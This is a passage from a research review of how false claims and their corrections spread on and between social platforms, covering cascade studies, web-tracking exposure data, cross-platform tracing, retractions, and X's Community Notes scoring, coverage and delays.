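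The true stories in the sample were separate news items, not replies to the false ones, so this result does not show that falsehoods spread further than their corrections, although people sometimes read it that way. If a false story about burnt ballots gets 5,000 retweets and a true story about a flood gets 800, we still don't know how many people retweeted the fact-check on the ballots, or whether they had also retweeted the false story. *The spread of true and false news online* explicitly draws this distinction when it describes the Facebook study by Friggeri and colleagues as more concerned with how fact-checking affects rumours than with how truth and falsehood differ.

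The true stories were also unusual. *Fact-check?* (2026) points out that fact-checks rarely confirm a claim, so a true story with a verdict is generally one that somebody had doubted. Other ways of choosing posts give different results. On Facebook, Friggeri and colleagues found that uploads of true rumours averaged 163 shares each and uploads of false ones 108, although users uploaded false rumours far more often. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) examined 15,256 tweets chosen by volunteers in the pilot of what became Community Notes. After adjusting for the author's following and other factors, it estimated that tweets the volunteers judged misleading got about 37 per cent fewer retweets than those they judged not misleading. Few users could see the notes at that stage, so the notes are unlikely to explain the gap. The volunteers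 tended to pick tweets from accounts with many followers, while professional fact-checkers more often examined stories from less influential accounts.

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread more broadly than true ones and more deeply, through longer chains of people. Juul and Ugander reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Larger cascades tend to be deeper, so false stories could spread more deeply simply because they attract more retweets. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by their pattern of spread (Stanford News, 2021). The method was able to detect differences in shape, since it found them between videos, images, news and petitions.

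The difference in size remains in the reanalysis. It suggests that false stories in this sample were more infectious, meaning that each person who saw one was more likely to pass it on, but otherwise spread in much the same way as true ones. If so, a platform could not use unusually long chains of sharing to identify falsehoods and warn readers before a fact-check.

Another reason to trust the sizes of the cascades more than their shapes is that Twitter's data attribute every retweet to the original author, even when the user came across the tweet through somebody else's retweet. Researchers therefore have to infer the chains, and their assumptions affect a cascade's shape but not its number of retweets. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt 28,062 of the cascades from the Vosoughi data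 under nine sets of assumptions about whom people were likely to retweet. They compared these versions with one another and with the original reconstruction, and in 122 of 135 comparisons, the depth, breadth or another measure of shape differed significantly.

### Whether the same people see both

Trace data from a platform show who posted a fact-check but not who read it. Web-tracking studies give a better measure of readership because they record the pages that consenting participants visit. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, examined the browsing of 2,525 Americans over five weeks around the election. Of these, 111 had read at least one article that the researchers could match to a fact-check debunking it. Only three, or 2.7 per cent, had also read that fact-check. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere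 from about 0.5 to 8 per cent, though even 8 per cent is low.

A general avoidance of fact-checkers does not explain this, because many readers of false articles did read fact-checks, but not the ones about those articles. An estimated 44.3 per cent of Americans visited an untrustworthy website during the period, and 42 per cent of them also visited a fact-checking site, compared with 12 per cent of everyone else. The gap may exist because people who read a lot of political news come across both kinds of site.

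The mismatch may arise partly because false articles can appear in readers' feeds unasked, while readers usually have to look for the fact-checks. Facebook was among the pages opened immediately before 15.1 per cent of visits to untrustworthy articles, compared with 5.9 per cent of visits to ordinary hard news. Readers rarely looked for more information afterwards, turning to Google within 30 seconds in only 2.0 per cent of cases.

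Moore and Dahlke (2023) found that Americans' exposure to untrustworthy websites was lower in 2020 than in 2016, even with a list of sites more than three times as long. To measure exposure to corrections, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, tracked the browsing of about 1,600 people around the 2020 election and used a language model to identify articles that challenged claims of widespread election fraud with facts and evidence. Biden supporters saw an average of 14.3 such articles and Trump supporters 3.5, although the two groups read similar amounts of news overall.

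Lavigne and colleagues traced the gap to two habits. Trump supporters read less about election fraud of any kind, and what they did read came more often from outlets that seldom challenged the claims. Within a given outlet, they did not noticeably avoid articles that did challenge them. In an accompanying experiment, a fact-check reduced false beliefs among Trump supporters too, which suggests that lack of exposure is the larger obstacle. The midterm study, which used quite different data, also found that right-leaning users had little contact with fact-checks.

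Both web-tracking studies miss much of what happens inside social media apps. They would not count people as exposed if they saw a false headline in a Facebook feed without opening the article, or if they read a correction in the comments beneath it.

### Missing claims, views and platforms

In the midterm data, fact-checked rumours differed from the rest in subject and size. Claims about people being kept from voting made up 24 per cent of the 135 rumours, but only 10 per cent of those with a fact-check. The median fact-checked rumour had 9,613 posts, compared with 1,687 for the others. A researcher who started from fact-checkers' archives would therefore overestimate the size of election rumours and underestimate the share about voter suppression. The Facebook sample is also biased towards larger cascades, because each additional share gave someone another chance to post the Snopes link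 the researchers used to find the cascade.

Nearly all the platform studies count posts or shares, not views, so a fact-check tweeted to a million followers counts the same as a rumour tweeted to ten. In the COVID-19 data, users who refuted false cures had about 40,000 followers on average, against about 6,000 for those who spread them, so the refutations may have reached more people than the counts suggest. But followers who already doubted the cures had little need of a refutation, and the data do not distinguish them from people who had seen the false claim.

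The evidence is also ageing. In 2023, a few months after the midterm data were complete, Twitter ended the free access these studies relied on. Recent research on X draws heavily on the notes data that the company still publishes. *Fact-check?*, for example, links these data to 47,899 posts from early 2026 in which users expressed doubt about something they had seen. None of the counts above covers TikTok or YouTube, and those for Facebook date from 2013 or earlier, before the company began putting fact-checkers' labels on posts.

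## Following the same claim from one platform to another

A researcher who found the Ohio story on both Facebook and TikTok would know only that it was present on each. To show that it had moved, the researcher would need evidence that the TikTok user got it from Facebook and not from another source, such as a neighbour who had driven past the fire. Showing that moderation had caused the move would be harder still. Even if the TikTok video had come an hour after a note appeared on the Facebook post, the user might have uploaded it anyway.

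Most studies that cover several platforms show that a claim appeared on each of them. Some also show that it moved from one platform to another, but hardly any can establish whether moderation caused the move.

### What a copy leaves behind

A claim can reach another platform as a link, a screenshot, a re-uploaded file, a translation or a retelling, each of which keeps only part of the original post.

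| Route | What arrives | What usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Link | A way back to the post, with any note or label it has now | The note, for readers who look only at the preview |
| Screenshot | The post as it looked at one moment | Any later note or label, and the post's address |
| Re-uploaded photograph or video | The picture or footage | The caption, author, date, replies and note, and often the embedded record of how the file was made |
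| Translation | The claim in another language | The note, and the wording that would lead a reader to an existing fact-check |
| Retelling | The claim, often shortened or embellished | Everything else |

A link to the original post is the best way to spread a correction to another platform, because anyone who follows it sees the current version of the post, including any correction. If the author deletes the post, the link stops working, but screenshots of the post remain.

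A claim can change as people retell it. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, users of several platforms accused FEMA, the US disaster agency, of obstructing rescuers. *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (Gerard, Blas and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how the story varied. A user on X wrote a single line about FEMA blocking private rescues, while a speaker on TikTok half asked whether it was turning volunteers away. On Telegram, the story had become one of a deliberate strategy to control resources. A fact-check about the volunteers would undermine all these versions, but it might not address the supposed strategy. A search for the exact wording used on X would miss the other two versions.

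### Trump's tweets on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit

A message is easiest to follow between platforms when it has one author and a known starting time. Between 1 November 2020 and 8 January 2021, Donald Trump posted 1,149 political tweets. Twitter labelled 303 of them, blocked 16 and left 830 alone. In *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021) traced these messages to Facebook, Instagram and Reddit.

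A label linked to more information about the disputed subject, and Twitter asked users to add a comment before they retweeted a labeled tweet. A block hid the tweet behind a warning and stopped users from liking, replying to or retweeting it, although they could still quote it. The blocked group also includes tweets that Trump had to remove before he could post again.

Blocking limited the spread of tweets on Twitter itself. Twitter generally blocked them within an hour, and retweets then levelled off. Labelled tweets, however, spread further and for longer than unlabelled ones. This does not show that the labels backfired, because Twitter chose which tweets to label by their content, and false statements about the vote might have attracted more attention anyway.

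Sanderson and colleagues looked for copies of each tweet on other platforms by searching public posts from the next 24 hours for its text or a link to it. On Facebook and Instagram they could also search the words inside images, which let them find screenshots. They checked 200 of the results by hand. All 100 from Facebook and Instagram referred directly to one of Trump's tweets, as did 76 of the 100 from Reddit.

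| Platform | Number of posts per message | Followers of the pages or forums that posted it | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Highest for blocked messages | Highest for blocked messages | Highest for blocked messages |
| Instagram | Highest for blocked messages | No data | Lowest for blocked messages, highest for those left alone |
| Reddit | Highest for blocked messages | More than five times as many for blocked messages | No data |

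Twitter reserved blocking for what it considered the worst violations, so the blocked messages may have spread on other platforms because they were the ones people most wanted to share, rather than because Twitter blocked them. The data from Twitter support this explanation. In their first hour, the blocked tweets gained retweets faster than either of the other groups, so they were already unusually popular when Twitter acted. With only 16 blocked messages, a few exceptional ones could also have raised the average considerably.

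The blocks may still have had some effect. People who could not retweet a message may have posted it on Facebook instead, or copied it there in protest. Sanderson and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these explanations. A better test would compare tweets that Twitter later blocked with unblocked tweets that were equally popular in their first few minutes. Researchers could also check whether copies on Facebook jumped immediately after each block.

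Neither explanation easily accounts for the low engagement on Instagram. Instagram and Facebook belong to the same company and had similar rules, yet blocked messages got the most engagement on Facebook and the least on Instagram. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that differences in features, audiences or enforcement may be responsible, but they could not tell which.

The study does show that people reproduced Trump's messages on other platforms, though some copies may have come from news reports or his other accounts. It also confirms the two-platform example's prediction that action on one platform can stop a story there without ending it on the other. But it doesn't confirm the more worrying result of the simulation by Murdock, Carley and Yağan, in which moderation on one platform made matters worse overall.

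Sanderson and colleagues do not report how many copies showed Twitter's label or warning, an important number for understanding how corrections spread. A link would have led readers to either one, but a screenshot taken in the first few minutes after posting probably would not have shown it. The study also mainly covers large public pages and groups on Facebook and Instagram, so it misses most of what ordinary users passed on to friends.

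### Into and out of WhatsApp

Researchers cannot search private chats, but they can join public groups or ask people to send in what they receive. For *Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021), Haroon, Arif and colleagues collected about 26,000 messages from 74 public WhatsApp groups between September 2020 and April 2021. They identified 89 widely forwarded messages that contained misinformation and compared them with 51 misleading tweets and 20 misleading YouTube videos.

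False stories travelled in both directions between WhatsApp and Twitter, but in different forms. Members of the WhatsApp groups posted screenshots of tweets by journalists and by political and religious leaders, apparently to make a story more credible. After Khadim Hussain Rizvi, the leader of a religious party, died in November 2020, screenshots and voice messages spread the story that he had started breathing again. It appeared in one group within minutes of his death and in others a couple of minutes later. Party officials took nearly another hour to refute it, which is still very fast for a correction.

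By contrast, photographs and videos that appeared on both WhatsApp and Twitter were usually on WhatsApp first. At the time, WhatsApp dropped the caption whenever somebody forwarded a picture or video, so people who posted it on Twitter wrote their own. One video of soldiers passing through a crowd of protesters appeared on Twitter with conflicting explanations of why the soldiers were chanting, and refuting one caption would not necessarily have refuted the other.

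Links, screenshots and short clips moved from YouTube to WhatsApp, but Haroon and colleagues saw no significant flow in the opposite direction. Some clips misled people only because somebody had cut them from a longer video or added an invented description while moving them to WhatsApp. In those cases the original video was accurate, so it had no note on YouTube for the copy to lose.

The WhatsApp groups did little to correct what arrived. Even when members realized that a story was false, they mostly did not confront the sender or complain to the group's administrator. But these members were strangers in groups that anyone could join through a public link, and relatives in a family chat may behave differently. Haroon and colleagues also matched small samples largely by hand, so their study documents the routes between platforms but not how often people use each one.

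A much larger study from Brazil found little overlap between platforms. In *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, Hale, Belisario and colleagues (2024) compared 49,422 messages that WhatsApp users sent to the tiplines of three fact-checking organisations with videos from Kwai, a short-video app similar to TikTok, and with 53.8 million tweets. They used software to group videos whose pictures matched. Of the 320 groups with at least ten videos, about half consisted almost entirely of WhatsApp videos, about a third consisted almost entirely of Kwai videos, and fewer than one in five had a real mixture.

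Written claims were harder to compare. The largest set of similar texts from the tiplines contained 175 messages alleging corruption at Brazil's election authority. These messages averaged 3,945 characters, while tweets were limited to 280. Hale and colleagues found 23 matching tweets, most of which repeated only the opening idea, that people would be disgusted if they knew what had happened behind the scenes. Brazilians have adapted this sentence to one scandal after another since a false story about the 1998 World Cup, so some of the 23 users may have been repeating an old joke without having seen the WhatsApp message.

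The dates also do not establish that the message moved from WhatsApp to Twitter. It first reached a tipline on 5 September, and the earliest matching tweet is from 3 October, but the Twitter collection began only on 20 September and could not have captured a tweet from before then.

The small overlap also does not prove that most claims stayed on one app. Brazil's election authority ran its own WhatsApp chatbot, where people could also submit doubtful material. Only 18 per cent of the videos sent to either the chatbot or the tiplines appeared in both, although all came from WhatsApp. For images the figure was 1 per cent. If two samples from the same app share so little, two samples from different apps would share little even if most claims circulated on both. The number of distinct texts also kept growing in proportion to the number of tipline users, which suggests that the samples were far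 from complete.

Kwai's own moderation also made the sample from the app less complete. During the campaign, Kwai stopped returning search results for the Portuguese words for "ballot boxes" and "elections". Before that, Hale and colleagues had judged 15 of the 20 most viewed results for "ballot boxes" to be misleading or meant to cast doubt on the election. Blocking the search made such videos harder for voters, researchers and fact-checkers to find.

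### From one language to another

A claim can change language on one platform or as it moves to another. To see how often claims cross languages, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gathered 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages for *Lost in Translation Multilingual Misinformation & Its Evolution*, concentrating on March 2020 to March 2022. They used software to compare the meanings of statements across languages, and treated statements rated as very similar as versions of one claim.

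About 11.7 per cent of the fact-checks dealt with a claim that appeared in at least one other fact-check. Roughly a third of these repeated claims appeared in more than one language. That share would have been much higher if language made no difference, so claims mostly stay within a language. Four-fifths of the claims that crossed languages stayed within one language family, though a family can be broad enough to include both Spanish and Hindi, as Indo-European does.

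The wording of a claim drifted with time. On a scale where identical statements score 1, the average similarity between indirectly linked versions of a claim fell from 0.80 to 0.73 over a year. Versions differed slightly more when they were in several languages. Readers and software may therefore find it hard to recognise a translated, year-old rumour in the original fact-check.

These figures describe the work of fact-checkers more directly than the movement of falsehoods. A rumour that circulates in ten languages counts as staying in one if only one organisation checks it. Fact-checkers are also concentrated in English. Of 181 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, 86 worked in English and only 11 in Spanish, the next most common language. The data also contain fact-checkers' summaries of claims, not the original posts, so some of the drift may come from how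 different journalists phrase the same rumour.

Because the data consist of corrections, they show that when a claim appears in two languages, readers of both had a fact-check available. The WhatsApp studies do not show this. It is unclear from the data whether the later fact-checkers adapted the earlier article or repeated the whole investigation. More than half of the closely matching fact-checks appeared within a week of each other, so different organisations may often have been working on the same claim at the same time.

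### Which platform had the claim first

When researchers can't ask people where they found a link, the timing of posts can provide evidence that it spread from one platform to another. *The Web Centipede* (Zannettou and colleagues, 2017) tracked links to mainstream and "alternative" news sites on Twitter, Reddit and the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The researchers fitted a Hawkes process, a model in which each appearance of a link temporarily raises the chance of another, on the same platform or elsewhere. The model uses the order and spacing of the links to estimate how many later appearances each community set off. By this measure, 4chan's politics board and a Reddit forum for Trump's supporters had a surprising amount of influence on Twitter.

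The method has difficulty distinguishing influence from a shared cause. If a television programme mentions an article, 4chan users may post the link within minutes and Twitter users an hour later, even if none of the Twitter users had seen 4chan. Following links also misses screenshots and retellings. An article from an alternative site is not necessarily false, so the study measured how communities influence news sharing more than how false claims move.

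Gerard and colleagues compared the meanings of posts rather than relying on links. They collected 5.73 million posts about the 2024 US presidential election from X, TikTok, Truth Social (Trump's platform) and Telegram. A language model reduced each post to the claims it made, and software grouped similar claims into 10,679 narratives. Of these, 2,943 (27.6 per cent) appeared on one platform at least 48 hours before they took off, defined as reaching ten posts, on another.

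Gerard and colleagues then checked whether activity on the earlier platform helped predict activity on the later one, beyond what the later platform's own history predicted. It did in 2,056 cases. This is stronger evidence than order alone, but they explicitly do not claim that one platform caused the activity on the other. Some of the narratives they studied were also true.

The platforms a study includes affect which one seems to come first. A false rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets spread from local Facebook groups to far-right networks on Gab and Telegram, then gained attention on X and came up in a presidential debate. Facebook and Gab were not in the data, so anyone who relied on these four platforms alone would have misidentified the rumour's origin.

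A delay of two days could still be useful to fact-checkers. Gerard and colleagues predicted with good accuracy which narratives would emerge on another platform, using earlier posts by users who had discussed similar subjects. Fact-checkers could then have a correction ready when the claim arrived. But the median fact-check in the 2022 midterm data took four days, so they would often need more than two days' warning.

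Claims appear on several platforms far more often than one platform shows a clear two-day lead. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) followed 2,513 narratives from the same election on X, TikTok and Truth Social, and found 99.2 per cent of them on at least two. They selected their narratives for a different purpose, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 99.2 per cent is also a poor measure of movement between platforms, because people on every platform discuss the same candidates, debates and hurricanes.

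The same caution applies to the 2026 midterms. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, keeps a *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* of false claims about the vote and where they appeared. By 19 October it had confirmed 382 appearances of 27 claims on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). A week later the totals had risen to 432 appearances and 32 claims, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

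In the earlier count, X had 55 per cent of the appearances, or about 210, leaving about 170 for the other 11 platforms. Fourteen of the 27 claims began in a post on X, but the totals do not show how the rest of the appearances came about. The average of 14 appearances per claim could include many posts on a single platform, and the count does not include views. X may also stand out partly because its posts are easier to search than videos or private groups. In a separate study of corrections on X, NewsGuard found that Community Notes had missed 93.1 per cent of the false election claims, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

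### Following statements about the Iran war

NewsGuard has identified 151 false claims about the war that began on 28 February 2026, and together they drew hundreds of millions of views. Mehmetcik (2026), in *Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades*, instead followed Trump's statements, whether true or false, from Truth Social to X and Bluesky. The study began with the 20 most shared of 213 posts and collected 1,386 responses on X and 8,505 on Bluesky.

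On X, 773 of the responses (55.8 per cent) were retweets of a single post by a prominent account. The post replied to people who said that Trump had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, only for more radical leaders to take over. Responses on Bluesky were more varied and often commented on Trump's behaviour instead of repeating the statement. A statement can therefore reach users on X mainly through one influential person's interpretation. A correction that addressed only Trump's original words might not answer what most users there had read.

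Other comparisons in the study are less reliable. Mehmetcik attributes the larger number of responses on Bluesky to real differences between the platforms. But the X search used three queries, one for each major event, while the Bluesky search used 20. Each query could return at most 1,000 posts, so the limit was 3,000 posts from X and 20,000 from Bluesky. This difference in method could also explain why Khamenei's death accounted for 71.6 per cent of the X sample but only 3.9 per cent of the Bluesky sample.

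The searches matched posts that shared important words with Trump's statements, and nobody checked a sample by hand to see how many were responses. Someone who wrote about ships in the Strait of Hormuz after watching the news could count as responding to a post they had never seen. Truth Social also did not let the study collect replies, so the study is missing any corrections that users posted there.

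Unequal access of this kind affects nearly all comparisons between platforms. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) dealt with it by estimating the prevalence of misinformation on each platform separately. For each of four European countries, fact-checkers examined 500 posts from each of six platforms, with widely viewed posts more likely to be sampled. This avoids treating a TikTok video and a LinkedIn post as interchangeable, and it gives more weight to what people see. But separate samples cannot show whether a claim on one platform came from another.

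### Whether the correction follows

Few studies measure whether a correction reaches the platforms a claim has spread to. Sanderson and colleagues traced Trump's messages but not replies to them or fact-checks of them. The Brazilian tiplines sent fact-checks to people who asked, but the comparison with Kwai and Twitter covered the claims, not the fact-checks. NewsGuard's count of appearances does not show how many had a correction beside them.

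In another study, conducted before Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, NewsGuard looked for posts on Meta's platforms that spread 30 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Only 14 per cent of the posts were labelled as false, although NewsGuard had already identified the narratives as false. The figure does not show how many posts went unlabelled because Meta's fact-checking partners had not assessed the narrative, and how many because Meta had failed to find copies of a narrative they had assessed.

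Scientific papers make it easier to study a claim and its correction together. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a dated notice telling readers not to rely on the paper any longer. Most papers also have a permanent identifier, which lets researchers find links to the same paper on social media, in news articles and in reference works. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) compared each of 3,851 retracted papers with unretracted papers from the same journal that had similar publication years, numbers of authors and author reputations.

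Papers that journals later retracted had attracted more attention after publication than papers that were not retracted. This was true on social media, but also in news outlets and reference works, where one might expect editors to filter out weak research. By the time of the retraction, people had largely stopped discussing the findings, and most of the discussion around that date was about the retraction itself.

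News of the retraction spread, but too late to reduce attention to the findings by much, because the findings had already done almost all of their spreading. The people who discussed the retraction may also not have been the ones who had read about the findings.

Informal criticism may have done better than the retractions. Peng and colleagues found that tweets about the retracted papers were more critical than tweets about the comparison papers, so some readers could have seen objections before the journal retracted the papers. But critical tweets are not always accurate, and these were on one platform while the findings were also circulating in the news.

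Journals may take years to investigate a paper before retracting it, whereas fact-checkers can often settle a rumour in days. A journal may also retract a paper for misconduct even if its main finding is true. But a retraction has an official date and identifies exactly what it withdraws. The story about the Ohio ballots has no identifier linking the Facebook post to the TikTok video, the forwarded WhatsApp message or the fact-check.

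## How community notes are chosen, how many falsehoods get one, and how late

A community note starts as a proposal that only other contributors can see. To become a contributor on X, a user needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of the platform's rules. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), they gain points, called rating impact, when their ratings match the verdict a note eventually receives, and lose points when they don't. Those with enough points can write notes.

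A note on X can have up to 280 characters and must cite a source. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Its status is "needs more ratings" until it has at least five ratings. X's algorithm may then class it as helpful and show it beneath the post, or class it as not helpful. The algorithm updates the status as ratings arrive, so a note can appear and later vanish. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the status becomes permanent two weeks after a contributor writes the note. If it still needs more ratings by then, it stays hidden.

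Meta's process is similar, but some of its rules differ. Meta ignores a contributor's ratings until they have submitted ten, and it offers raters only two options, "helpful" and "not helpful". Its two-week period starts when the note appears, not when somebody writes it. The author of a post can ask for a further review by different contributors. When contributors leave the programme, Meta removes their notes, including those already on display.

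### The scoring formula

If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. Its algorithm instead estimates how helpful raters find a note after allowing for their usual sympathies. It first turns each rating into a number: 0 for "not helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 1 for "helpful". Then, as the explainer *Community Notes by X* sets out, it models each rating as a sum of four terms:

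predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall average is the same for every rating. Leniency is higher for raters who approve of a larger share of notes. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The algorithm infers contributors' viewpoints entirely from how they have rated notes, and X doesn't ask about their politics.

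The algorithm estimates all these numbers by minimising the squared differences between the predicted and actual ratings. It uses only the ratings that exist, a tiny fraction of all the possible pairs of raters and notes. It also penalises large values, more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoint. If either term could explain a note's good ratings, the algorithm therefore attributes most of them to viewpoint. The helpfulness term that remains is the note's score.

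X displays a note if its score is above 0.40, and lets the score of a displayed note fall to 0.39 before removing it. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) recalculated scores from X's public data in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, and the same threshold appears in their results, which they have since extended to June 2026.

Suppose three contributors each propose a note for the Ohio post about burnt ballots. The overall average is 0.2, every rater has a neutral leniency of 0, and the raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

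| Proposed note | First camp rating it helpful | Second camp rating it helpful | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks the poster's party | 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.50 | Hidden |
| Links to the fact-check | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Shown |
| Links to the fact-check but adds a jibe | 100% | 30% | 0.45 | 0.35 | Shown |

For the first note, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for one camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the other, which matches how they voted. The second note has less enthusiastic support but a higher score, because viewpoint explains none of that support. The third note shows that bridging can let a note appear even if most of one camp dislikes it, as long as the other camp likes it enough.

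The relative size of the camps doesn't affect the score in this example. If the first camp had 90 raters and the second ten, the first note would have 90 per cent approval and still score 0.30.

The example leaves out the penalty, fixes the raters' viewpoints in advance and ignores "somewhat helpful" ratings. The penalty matters most when all the raters come from one camp. If five people in the first camp rate a note helpful and nobody in the second rates it, any helpfulness and viewpoint that add up to 0.8 fit the ratings perfectly. If the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, the algorithm gives the note a helpfulness of about 0.13 and a viewpoint of about 0.67. The note therefore stays hidden despite unanimous approval, until somebody from the other camp rates it.

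X's full system runs several versions of the model, four of which account for 89.4 per cent of the notes it publishes.

None of the terms measures accuracy. The system relies on the assumption that people who usually disagree will seldom agree on a false correction.

### How many proposed notes appear

Most community notes are never rated either helpful or not helpful. At the latest count by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, 87.1 per cent of the notes written on X since January 2024 still needed more ratings, 9.4 per cent were rated helpful and 3.5 per cent not helpful. The helpful share has been broadly falling since May 2024.

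Health notes follow almost the same pattern. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 English-language health notes from X and found that 87.9 per cent never left "needs more ratings" status. Meta has released much less information, but one of its executives said in September 2025 that 6 per cent of more than 15,000 notes had appeared publicly.

These percentages do not measure the share of falsehoods that get a note. Many hidden notes should stay hidden because they are wrong, duplicate another note or dispute an opinion. Contributors to X can also write notes saying that a post needs no correction, and the public never sees these. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that, on about 69 per cent of posts with more than one proposed note, contributors disagreed about whether the post was misleading.

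In their data, about 1.28 million posts had a proposed note, and 10.5 per cent of those posts displayed one at some point. The figure was 13.9 per cent if at least one contributor had objected that no note was needed, and 4.9 per cent if nobody had. Objections are unlikely to help a note, so a better explanation is that widely seen posts attract more objections and more ratings.

### Audits that begin with false posts

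The notes data omit false posts for which nobody proposed a note, so researchers need a list of false posts from another source to estimate coverage. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), the audit for Indicator described earlier, used posts that AFP had fact-checked. This list may make the estimate somewhat too high, because contributors could use AFP's articles as sources, which they cannot do for falsehoods that nobody has checked.

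NewsGuard compiled its own list for the 2026 midterms and found that notes missed 93.1 per cent of "false claims" on X, though this figure seems to refer to posts. The Straits Times reported that only 13 of the posts NewsGuard identified carried a note, which implies a total of 188 or 189 posts. Two days before NewsGuard published this result, its election tracker contained only 27 claims. If the study used that list, many of the posts must have repeated the same claims, and the 13 notes could have covered as many as 13 of the 27, nearly half, even though most posts had no note. The posts without notes included at least four false claims from Elon Musk, who had 241.5 million followers.

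Two further samples come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) selected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and another 50 with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. The hurricane posts had more than 111 million views in total, and the shooting posts had more than 18 million.

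| Audit | Posts examined | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| Mantzarlis | Instagram posts that AFP had fact-checked | 3.0% |
| Mantzarlis | X posts that AFP had fact-checked | 20.5% |
| NewsGuard | X posts with false claims about the 2026 midterms | 6.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 50 popular X posts about the hurricanes | 10% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 50 popular X posts about the Trump shooting | Just over 20% |

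None of these is a random sample of false posts, and the two from ISD are small. Users also sometimes delete their posts after a note appears, so an audit of only the posts still online may miss some of the system's successes. Even so, roughly four-fifths or more of the posts had no note in each of the four samples from X, which cover different subjects and were selected in different ways.

In the ISD samples, half of the hurricane posts with no visible note had a proposed note that had not yet received the necessary ratings, and the other half had no proposal. Of the posts about the shooting with no visible note, only about 15 per cent had a proposal. Faster or more generous rating could therefore have made notes visible on many of the hurricane posts but on few of those about the shooting, because most of those had no proposed note to rate.

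### How late notes appear

The notes that do appear on X typically come more than half a day after the post. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median delay of 15.3 hours for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. de la Fuente and colleagues found 15.6 hours for English-language posts in the year to March 2025, and another analysis by Chuai and colleagues found 18.1 hours. The average delay in Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data was much longer, at 65.7 hours, because some notes appeared many days late.

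Much of the delay comes before anyone proposes a note. In the health data, the median time from a post to its first proposed note was 10.4 hours, and the median time from that note to a first verdict, favourable or not, was 7.2 hours. The slowest tenth of first notes came more than two days after the post.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes written sooner after a post were more likely to be rated helpful, and that the successful ones were approved faster. Late notes may do less well because fewer raters still see the post, although posts that attract a note quickly may also be easier to correct.

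Notes can be especially slow in a crisis. The median delay for the hurricane posts was 46 hours, though based on only five notes. Many of the claims were about the disaster agency FEMA, and some discouraged people from accepting its help, so a correction two days later could have come too late for people who needed that help.

Notes are not necessarily slower than professional fact-checks. In the study of the 2022 midterms by Wack, Duskin and Hodel, the median fact-check appeared four days after the first post about a rumour. But the delay for a note runs from the post it appears on, which may repeat a claim that fact-checkers dealt with months earlier. Some notes are quick because a fact-check already exists. According to research by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, which de la Fuente and colleagues cite, notes that linked to a fact-checking organisation appeared on average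 90 minutes earlier than other notes.

Political subjects do not seem to slow notes down. In the ISD data, the median delay was 13.2 hours for political posts and 16.8 hours for the rest. These figures include only posts that got a note, so they do not show whether political disagreement kept other notes from appearing. In November 2025, after criticism that notes were too slow, X began testing a new way of combining scores.

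### Why accurate notes stay hidden

A note can fail because too few people rate it or because those who do disagree. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, found evidence of the first problem in notes about vaccines. They took 2,250 posts for which contributors to X had proposed notes and, without showing the notes, asked 382 Americans how believable the posts were and how hard they would be to fact-check.

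Only 6.9 per cent of the posts had a visible note. The share was 9.3 per cent when a participant judged the claim very easy to check, and 5.0 per cent when they judged it very difficult. Claims that seemed harder to check were also more believable. Posts that scored high on both difficulty and believability, the ones most likely to mislead people, had a note only 4.6 per cent of the time.

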